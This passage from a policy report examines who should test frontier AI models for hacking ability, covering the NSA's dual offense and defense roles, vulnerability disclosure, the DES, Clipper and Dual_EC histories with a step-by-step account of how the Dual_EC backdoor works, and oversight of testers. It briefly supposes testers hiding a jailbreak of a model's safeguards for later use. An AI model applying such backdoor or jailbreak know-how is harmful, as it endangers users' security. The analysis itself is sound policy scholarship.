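CAISI has no comparable statute. Exemption 4 would protect a developer's technical secrets, but CAISI would find it harder to use the exemption to withhold a score its own staff produced. Exemption 5 would protect drafts and internal advice, but not usually a final policy. If CAISI tested a model in a classified setting, as its agreements allow, Exemption 1 would apply as it does at the NSA. Someone seeking an unclassified CAISI result on a released model would have a fair chance in court, while someone seeking the same kind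 of result from the NSA would have very little chance.

Protect Democracy's lawsuit shows how far civilian offices can go in refusing to release records. The group asked four of them for records in August 2026 and sued on 1 September. It did not sue the NSA or NIST. It requested the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants and the legal authority for the program, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) justified the request by arguing that the administration had already retaliated against AI companies, so the public shouldn't simply trust it to treat them fairly.

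One of the four was the National Cyber Director's office, which DeBacker thought in 2021 was exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The office now treats itself as subject to the act. In March 2026 it proposed its first rules for handling requests and affirmed a commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure" (Office of the National Cyber Director, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*, 2026).

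The president's science office made the first release, of 132 pages, in September. Officials had blacked out nearly all of it, and the rest revealed little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides then reached an agreement, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

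That refusal came on 30 October, when the National Cyber Director's office withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the government's list of them:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
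| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's claim of Exemption 1 for the framework is odd, because a White House official said in August that the framework was unclassified. Either officials classified some of it later or the August description was wrong. For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats. CAISI might be able to use that law too, which would make it less different from the NSA.

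Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework. He told the Daily Signal that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". His argument is strong against the privilege for internal deliberations, because a finished framework is no longer advice about what to decide. But the government also invoked the privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

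The 28 messages on the list of withheld records date from 25 June to 17 September and identify partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. Officials were therefore still approving early users more than six weeks after they finished the framework. As Bot Mutiny described it, the list doesn't name the companies or their models, but the public might not have learned even this much without the lawsuit.

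### Whether a civilian home means openness

CAISI's agreements with developers give little sign that a civilian tester will be an open one, though the center's supporters often assume it will. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. When CAISI announced its newer agreements in May 2026, it promised better products and a clear understanding of AI "in government", but no public reports. The two evaluations that Budd cited in his letter were both of Chinese models that CAISI could download without permission. CAISI depends on American developers for early access, so it has some reason to be more careful about publishing what it finds in their models.

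The June halt is further evidence against relying on a civilian body. White House officials told the center to stop publishing, and no law required it to continue. The NSA can publish when it chooses, and it regularly issues security advice.

Still, the NSA keeps its work secret unless someone decides to release it, while CAISI went silent only because someone ordered it to. Within three weeks, a national newspaper had reported that order and a Republican senator had objected in writing. NIST also invites anyone to criticize its draft methods, whereas Executive Order 14409 provides for no public comment on the cyber benchmark. Secrecy is easier to notice and challenge at a civilian agency, but only a duty to publish, in the agreements or in law, would stop officials from imposing it again.

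## Whether an agency that exploits software flaws can judge models fairly

Outsiders can't repeat a classified test, so they have to trust the agency that runs it. The NSA is hard to trust because it both protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. These missions conflict when somebody finds a software flaw. To protect American networks, the NSA should tell the software's maker, which can repair the flaw, but to spy through the flaw, it has to keep it secret. It can't do both, because a foreign ministry and an Ohio hospital may run the same version of Windows.

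One official, General Joshua Rudd, is responsible for both missions. He directs the NSA, commands the military's Cyber Command and, as "National Manager", oversees the security of classified and military systems. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation, he promised a "strategic balance between the distinct roles".

A model such as Mythos brings this conflict into AI testing because the NSA would have reason both to report it as a danger and to keep it as a tool. This could bias the agency in several ways. It might label a model too readily, since the label makes early access possible. It might want a model held back because companies would use it to repair flaws that the agency is exploiting. Testers who found a way around a model's safeguards might not tell the developer, so that the agency could use the method against a foreign government that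 had adopted the model. If a test revealed a new flaw in a common router, the agency would have to choose between reporting the flaw and exploiting it. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review period to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications".

### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The process dates from about 2010, and the White House published its current rules in November 2017. It has four steps:

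1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the software's maker reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, a board of ten departments and agencies weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw, against its value for spying or law enforcement. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and a member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
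4. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If the board keeps it, members reconsider the decision at least once a year.

The Commerce Department, the Treasury and Homeland Security have seats on the board, so the NSA doesn't decide alone. But a flaw can stay out of the process if an agency obtained it under a confidentiality agreement with a company or a foreign partner. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, describes the whole process as "tilted toward secrecy".

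The public figures are hard to interpret. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how long the agency used the flaws before disclosing them, and the ones it kept may have been the most powerful. According to a later government report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, ten of which the board had first considered in earlier years. The report included no public count of the flaws that agencies kept.

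EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files, is a well-known case of a secret the NSA failed to keep. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and that some officials had asked whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

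In May 2017, attackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used EternalBlue, a hacking tool leaked from the National Security Agency, to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, Russian military hackers, according to the US government, used the same tool in NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Many victims had not installed Microsoft's repair, so earlier disclosure of the flaw might not have saved all of them, but it would have given them years to install the repair instead of two months.

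OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* (2020) reports that the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows 10 in January 2020, and that the Washington Post called the disclosure a major shift toward defense. One disclosure can't show how the agency handles the flaws it keeps secret. A commentary in OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2020) was more skeptical, arguing that the struggle between offense and defense makes the government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose very hard to carry out.

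Models that find software flaws can make it less valuable to keep a flaw secret, because a secret flaw is useful only until others find it. In 2017 researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stock of secret flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that a flaw stays undisclosed for five years is 0.943⁵, or about 75 percent. If widely available models raised the yearly rate to 50 percent, a figure invented for illustration, the chance would fall to 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

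If a model that good at finding software flaws became public, the NSA would have a strong reason to disclose the flaws it knew about. The agency would also have a reason to want the model's release delayed. The equities process doesn't cover decisions about release, because it deals with individual flaws rather than the models that find them.

Companies now have some of this choice too. CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking* points out that the usual practice of telling the software's maker about a flaw, waiting for a repair and then publishing is under strain when a private company's model can find in hours flaws that took a skilled researcher months to find. An AI developer could report such flaws to the software's makers. If it reported them only to the NSA under a confidentiality agreement, the flaws could fall outside the equities process.

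### A tester that is also a customer

The NSA also wants frontier models for its own work. In August 2026, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and added that "we're going to take advantage of that". He was talking partly about procurement. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) describes the aim as getting the best AI technology into the agency faster. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers, or testing how well classified networks withstand the model.

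The president has ordered the agency to buy AI models quickly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It came out on 5 June 2026, three days after the executive order on testing, and gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to speed up their purchasing so that security staff would not have weaker models than the public.

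The memorandum also affects the NSA's relations with companies whose models the agency may label. Security agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or secretly alter a model they depend on. Defense and intelligence officials must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A developer could therefore be negotiating a sale to the NSA while the agency's director decides whether to label its next model. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) linked the contract rules to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

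NSPM-11 also tells the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI in national security work. These tests help agencies, as buyers, judge whether a model is reliable and controllable enough for soldiers and analysts, while the executive order's benchmark is meant to determine whether a model is dangerous enough at hacking to need special handling. The memorandum bans unlawful surveillance and makes agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed those assurances as "lip service".

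The NSA can still be a good tester even though it is a customer, because a buyer that relies on a product has good reason to learn its faults. It also urgently needs to measure hacking ability accurately for defense. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had told him that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems" (Defense One, 2026). That is Warner's account of a conversation, but if it is even roughly right, the NSA has a lot to lose by underrating such a model.

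The agency has tried Mythos for both missions. It was already using the model in April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), although the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to a later New York Times report, relayed by Defense One, the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and seeing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The second use makes a dangerous model more attractive to the agency and may lead it to want such a model released only to its own analysts.

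### From DES to the Clipper chip

The NSA and NIST's half-century of joint work on cryptography is the longest record of a spy agency helping a civilian body set technical standards. Ciphers protect bank transfers and medical records as well as the messages that the NSA wants to read. Better ciphers therefore help the agency secure communications but make its spying harder.

In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, asked for a cipher that everyone could use. IBM supplied the design of what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and the NSA advised on it. The cipher uses tables to scramble messages, and neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain how they had chosen the tables. Critics suspected a back door, a hidden weakness that lets someone who knows about it read the messages.

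The DES tables turned out to resist differential cryptanalysis far better than most alternatives would have. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published this attack in 1990. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, looks for differences that appear in the results more often than chance would predict, and works back toward the key. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency had worked with IBM to strengthen the tables.

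According to the same history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key to 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values, and a 48-bit key would have had 256 times fewer. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. So the NSA made DES stronger against clever attacks but kept it breakable by anyone who could afford enough computers. In the 1970s, very few organizations besides the NSA could.

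In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which widened the NSA's role by putting its director in charge of securing computers that held "sensitive" as well as classified information, even in civilian agencies. The directive also encouraged private companies to accept the NSA's help. Officials later visited companies that sold access to databases and asked about limiting what foreigners could look up, which alarmed librarians, businesses and members of Congress.

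Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting unclassified civilian systems and left the NSA to offer technical advice. A House committee had reported that many officials thought the NSA was unsuited to the civilian job because it was so inclined to restrict information. Their objection is close to the present argument about AI.

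The law made NIST responsible for the standards, but most of the expertise remained at the NSA. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to set up a joint working group, with three members from each, to review proposed standards. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that the agreement seemed to give the NSA more authority than the law had intended. The NSA also designed the digital signature standard that NIST proposed in 1991. The first version limited keys to 512 bits, and NIST allowed up to 1,024 only after outside cryptographers complained.

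In April 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to give telephones strong encryption that the police could still unlock with a court's permission. The NSA designed the cipher and kept it secret. The Treasury and NIST would each hold half of the key to every chip, so NIST, the civilian standards body, was also part of the surveillance plan. NIST adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although almost all the public comments opposed it.

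Later in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, got a working device and found a mistake in the chip that the NSA had overlooked. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data from which the police could recover the key. The receiving chip accepted the block only if a 16-bit checksum was right, but such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average, and then use encryption that the police could not unlock. Few people bought the chips, and the government soon gave up on them. The cipher itself was sound, and cryptographers found no back door in it when the NSA published it in 1998.

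### How the Dual_EC generator could betray its users

The strongest evidence against the partnership comes from Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST included in a standard in 2006. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a fixed rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding up that many copies of it. A computer can do this quickly, but on a well-chosen curve, finding the number from the resulting point would take impossibly long.

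The standard fixed two public points, P and Q. A user's computer starts with a secret number s₁ and does this:

1. It multiplies Q by s₁, takes the first coordinate of the resulting point, drops the top 16 bits and hands over the rest as random output.
2. It multiplies P by s₁ and keeps the first coordinate of that point as the next secret number, s₂.
3. It repeats both steps with s₂, then s₃, and so on.

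In symbols, where x(…) means the first coordinate of a point:

output rᵢ = x(sᵢQ), without its top 16 bits

next secret sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person sees one output, r₁, and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. One of them leads back to the point s₁Q. Multiplying this point by d gives

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

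and the first coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next secret number. The attacker can check the guess against the next output and then predict every number the generator will produce. Someone who doesn't know d would have to solve the slow backward problem to do the same.

The NSA had supplied the points. Because the standard was public, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft were able to show in 2007 that such a d could exist, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had it. NIST kept the generator in the standard anyway. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of this one. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in a widely used product. RSA denied ever intending to weaken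 its products.

Nobody outside the government has seen d, so the back door remains an inference, though a very strong one. The NSA may have thought it safe because only the holder of d could use it. But as with EternalBlue, a weakness that suited one government could also serve somebody else. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC with its own Q, and in 2012 intruders secretly replaced that point with another. The change could have let them read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private, and the company didn't announce the discovery until December 2015.

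NIST advised people to stop using the generator in September 2013 and dropped it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014. Its outside advisory committee then asked seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, to review what had gone wrong. They reported in July 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and needed more cryptographers of its own. They concluded that NIST could keep seeking the agency's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary.

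In June 2015 the House voted 383 to 43 for an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie that barred NIST from spending money to consult the NSA or the CIA in order to alter cryptographic standards. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) recounts that the amendment never became law. Such a ban could have prevented Dual_EC, but in the 1970s it would also have kept the NSA from helping with the tables in DES.

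### The elliptic-curve seeds

Dual_EC led people to re-examine other numbers that the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, including P-256, which now protects much of the internet. Each curve came from a seed, a long number that a public formula turned into the curve. The NSA had provided the seeds without explaining where they came from. It could in theory have tried many seeds until it found one that produced a curve weak against an attack only it knew.

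Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator. If so, deliberate selection is much less plausible. The NSA might have prevented the suspicion by explaining the seeds at the start, so its silence hurt trust in the standard whether or not it had done anything wrong.

NIST handled its next set of ciphers more openly. Quantum computers will break both RSA (an older method based on multiplying large prime numbers) and elliptic curves if engineers can build large enough ones. In 2016 NIST invited researchers around the world to propose replacements and to attack one another's designs in public. One candidate, SIKE, lasted until 2022, when two researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary processor. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, called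 the process a particularly good example of preparing for ciphers to fail.

### What the NSA and NIST did in December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government first and withheld their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

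Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA had publicly told those who run national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers. In a press release quoted in Schneier (2026), *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the agency acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Its instructions included listing every place where a system relies on vulnerable ciphers and planning to replace hardware that can't support the new ones, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

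Cryptographers worked out more from the NSA's detailed guidance. According to a summary of the advice by Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), many current elliptic curves are weaker than people had thought, but certain others and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits remain acceptable. A source Schneier considered reliable told him that P-256 was among the broken curves. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

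NIST, which sets the civilian standards, was less informative, and its statement of 3 December named no algorithms. NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, urged organizations to adopt them quickly and called for reassessing how long the old ciphers would remain adequate. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* noted that NIST promised to retire the old standards earlier but gave no dates. Soghoian observed that the agency many cryptographers distrust had become their most useful source of technical information.

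This is good evidence that the NSA can put defense ahead of spying. The agency had learned of a weakness that might have been valuable for spying, and it told people to stop relying on the affected ciphers. But it could no longer hope to keep the weakness secret, because two companies had found it independently and laboratories in China might do so too. The agency also wrote its advice for its own networks, where some secrets have to last 75 years. Bellovin warned that the NSA's threat model is "probably not your threat model", so an online shop reading the same advice has to work out for itself how urgent the change is.

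Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, Soghoian argues, its silence deprived everyone else of the chance to change ciphers gradually. The agency's past advice is mixed evidence. In 2005 it urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves, and it approved P-256 for protecting information up to the secret level, which would have been reckless if it thought foreign spies could break the curve. In 2015 it told those who had not yet switched to save their money for post-quantum ciphers, and it replaced P-256 with a larger curve on its recommended list. Hidden knowledge would explain that change, but so would ordinary caution. Soghoian doubts that the equities process covers attacks on the mathematics of a cipher, so its board may never have considered such a case.

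In private, the administration also asked at least three companies to pause their work on this mathematics, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article by VandeHei (2026). The companies had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress, and one fear was that China would steal the work. Preventing theft is a sensible reason for a pause, but an agency that wanted to protect its own secret codebreaking methods would have made the same request. Anthropic and OpenAI objected in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

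VandeHei also reported that the NSA vets unreleased models far more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". Accounts differ on who rejected or pulled back several models. Freedom Bunker's summary says the administration did, whereas *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a repost of the article on the forum LessWrong, says the NSA did. If the NSA made those decisions, its influence over releases goes well beyond the label that Executive Order 14409 lets its director assign.

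### Where AI tests differ from cipher standards

Dual_EC put a suspected weakness into products that people used every day. An NSA benchmark can't plant a back door in the AI model it measures, but a biased one would produce a wrong label, a missing warning or early access that served espionage more than defense. The history of cryptography is a good reason to guard against these outcomes, though it can't show how likely they are, because the NSA strengthened the tables in DES and almost certainly weakened Dual_EC.

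The conflict also affects only part of AI testing. The NSA gains little from misjudging whether a model helps with biological weapons or discriminates against loan applicants. It has the most at stake in hacking and codebreaking, where it also knows the most and where the executive order gives the decision to its director.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has skewed an evaluation of an AI model, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Shumow and Ferguson worked from a published standard, and Blaze had a device to experiment with. Researchers would have neither if the benchmark were classified. Secrecy could also lead the agency's critics to distrust tests that may be fair, as they distrusted the elliptic-curve seeds for years.

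The 2014 reviewers' advice also applies to CAISI. NIST was legally responsible for civilian cryptography when it adopted Dual_EC, but it trusted the NSA too much. CAISI has few technical staff, so it could easily come to trust the NSA's classified findings about hacking in the same way. To avoid that, some of its staff would need clearances, access to the models and enough skill to repeat the NSA's tests.

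### Commerce's interest in selling AI

The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest. Its legal mission is to foster and promote American trade, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered it to run a program for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to models. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* lists such exports among the goals of the administration's AI Action Plan. A CAISI report that an American model was easy to hijack could lose exporters in the program a sale, while a report that a Chinese model was weak might help them win one.

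CAISI's best-known public reports from 2025 and 2026 found fault with Chinese models, as one would expect from this incentive, but that doesn't show that CAISI slanted them. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported the model's best results along with its worst, and outsiders could rerun the public benchmarks. The risk of bias is greater in what CAISI leaves out. It has published no comparable series on the unreleased American models it tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats them as severely.

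Congress has separated promotion from safety before. It split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed promoting aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties. Unlike the reactor and aircraft licenses those agencies could issue, a CAISI score doesn't authorize anything, so a lenient one would do harm by misleading officials and customers who relied on it.

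The Commerce Department hasn't always been lenient, either. In June its secretary forced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, which hurt an American company and its foreign sales. The department both controls exports for security and promotes them for commerce, and the secretary can choose between these missions. CAISI's testers work under that secretary, much as the NSA's defenders work under the general who also commands its hackers.

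## Who can check the overseer

A general who puts spying before defense, or a commerce secretary who puts exports before safety, can do less harm if someone else can question and reverse the decision. The president can do so by dismissing either official. Congress, inspectors general, auditors and judges have weaker powers, and most of them find the NSA harder to examine than NIST.

### Appointment and dismissal

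The president can dismiss the head of every body in this dispute without giving a reason.

| Post | Senate confirms? | Who can dismiss | Main committees in Congress | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA director | Yes | President | Intelligence, armed services | The NSA's own |
| Director of National Intelligence | Yes | President | Intelligence | The intelligence community's |
| National Cyber Director | Yes | President | Homeland security | None |
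| NIST director | Yes | President | House Science, Senate Commerce | The Commerce Department's |
| CAISI director | No | Commerce secretary and, in practice, the White House | House Science, Senate Commerce | The Commerce Department's |

Senators can question nominees and extract promises during confirmation, such as General Rudd's promise to balance the NSA's two roles, but they have no say in a dismissal. The Senate doesn't vote on CAISI's director, because Congress never created the post.

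A president can also leave an agency without a confirmed head. As of June 2026, CISA had not had one since Trump returned to office, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Jay Clayton, an intelligence chief, now also runs the National Cyber Director's office because of a 1998 law that protects the Senate's role in appointments. The law generally bars nominees from temporarily filling the posts they are nominated for. Trump had made Kirsten Davies acting director but then decided to nominate her for the permanent post, so she became an adviser to the office, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

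### Committees, inspectors general and auditors

The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, often in closed sessions, while the House Science and Senate Commerce committees oversee NIST, mostly in public. Members of the intelligence committees can see classified results that the science committees may never hear about, but can't easily tell the public what is wrong with a test or ask outside scientists to check it.

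By law the president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Testing an American company's model before its release may not count as an intelligence activity, so the NSA could argue that this duty doesn't cover its benchmark. Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The committees can still ask for one, and a director who depends on them for money and legal powers would be unwise to refuse.

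Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking from inside an agency and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The NSA's inspector general can read classified records, which probably makes that office the best existing check on a biased benchmark. It could find out, for example, whether testers had hidden a jailbreak from a developer so that the agency could use it. But the defense secretary can halt an inquiry to protect national security, as long as Congress is told. White House offices have no inspector general, so moving CAISI officials there would make their work harder to investigate.

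Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has better protection. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. The GAO's powers come from statute, so it doesn't need the president's permission even though, as Hickok objects, the executive order gives it no role. It can sue most agencies for records, but its powers are weaker at the NSA because it can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

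Congress also has to want the audits. In 2008 David Walker, then head of the GAO, told senators that the agency still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it because nobody was sending requests. Auditors could examine CAISI's unclassified work much more easily, though they would have to protect developers' trade secrets.

### What a developer could take to court

Suppose the NSA labels Heron, a model from the invented company Larkfield, after Heron solves 31 of 50 hacking tasks. Larkfield suspects the testers gave Heron three attempts at each task. With one attempt at each, Heron would have solved about 14.

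Section 5(c) of the executive order prevents Larkfield from suing under the order. The usual alternative is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts review an agency's final actions. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The label has no legal consequences under the order, because Larkfield may sell Heron as before. A judge would therefore probably dismiss the case without considering how many attempts Heron had.

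Larkfield could argue instead that the government denied it due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes someone's property or liberty. But the Supreme Court held in 1976 that damage to a reputation isn't enough by itself to support such a claim. Larkfield would have a better case if another official used the label to take something from it.

In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled two years later that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, but the court would not review the president's judgment that the projects were dangerous. Under that precedent, Larkfield might get an unclassified summary of the test, but not the questions and perhaps not the number of attempts.

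A company can also claim that officials are punishing it for its views, but it needs evidence of their motive. The Brennan Center noted that a federal judge concluded the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had attacked Anthropic openly, but a company would have much less evidence if an official labeled its model a risk in a classified memo.

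Suppose Congress had given a civilian agency the power to restrict labeled models, and the agency's published rule set the threshold at 60 percent with one attempt per task. The label would have legal consequences, so Larkfield could sue. If the company showed that the testers had allowed three attempts, a court would very likely set the label aside because the agency had broken its own rule.

Larkfield could also challenge the rule itself if the agency had ignored serious objections raised during public comment. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not adequately explained its reasons.

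Larkfield would still lose many arguments, because judges usually defer to an agency on scientific questions, such as whether 50 tasks are a good measure of hacking. If Larkfield won, the agency could often label Heron again with better reasons. The case might also take a year or more, by which time Heron could be out of date. A judge can suspend a label in the meantime, but Larkfield would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would do it irreparable harm.

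These rights come from the statute and the published rules, and a civilian agency can lack both. CAISI has no such rules, and its scores have no more legal effect than the NSA director's label. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company challenging Lutnick's June directive has to argue mainly that he violated the Constitution or exceeded his powers. OpenAI had even less to challenge over GPT-5.6, because officials had only made a request.

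Congress could also give developers a right to challenge the NSA's label. The main obstacle would then be that the benchmark is classified, so a judge might have to examine the evidence without showing it to the developer.

### How CAISI lost two directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, about a year after her appointment and weeks after Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal. A change of head under a new president is normal, but what happened in 2026 was more unusual.

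In April, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. He held the job for four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign. The Associated Press later wrote that he had been hired and then fired within days.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Daily Signal later changed Mitchell's article, which had originally said that Burns would leave CAISI. The accounts differ on whether Burns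 had fully taken up the job, but either way he lost it before anyone could judge his work.

In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the top Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The timing fits that explanation, though the Commerce official did not give it. It was also reasonable to object that Burns would have had to judge the models of his former employer and its competitors. But officials usually deal with such conflicts by selling any shares and staying out of certain decisions, and the department could have settled this before it chose him.

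Fall had a more conventional government background. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. In its announcement, the department praised his "scientific leadership" and called him CAISI's next director.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. The department gave no reason and Trump's spokesperson declined to comment, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, didn't mention this. Khanna's letter treated Fall's exit as another White House dismissal, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether he left freely.

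Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in November.

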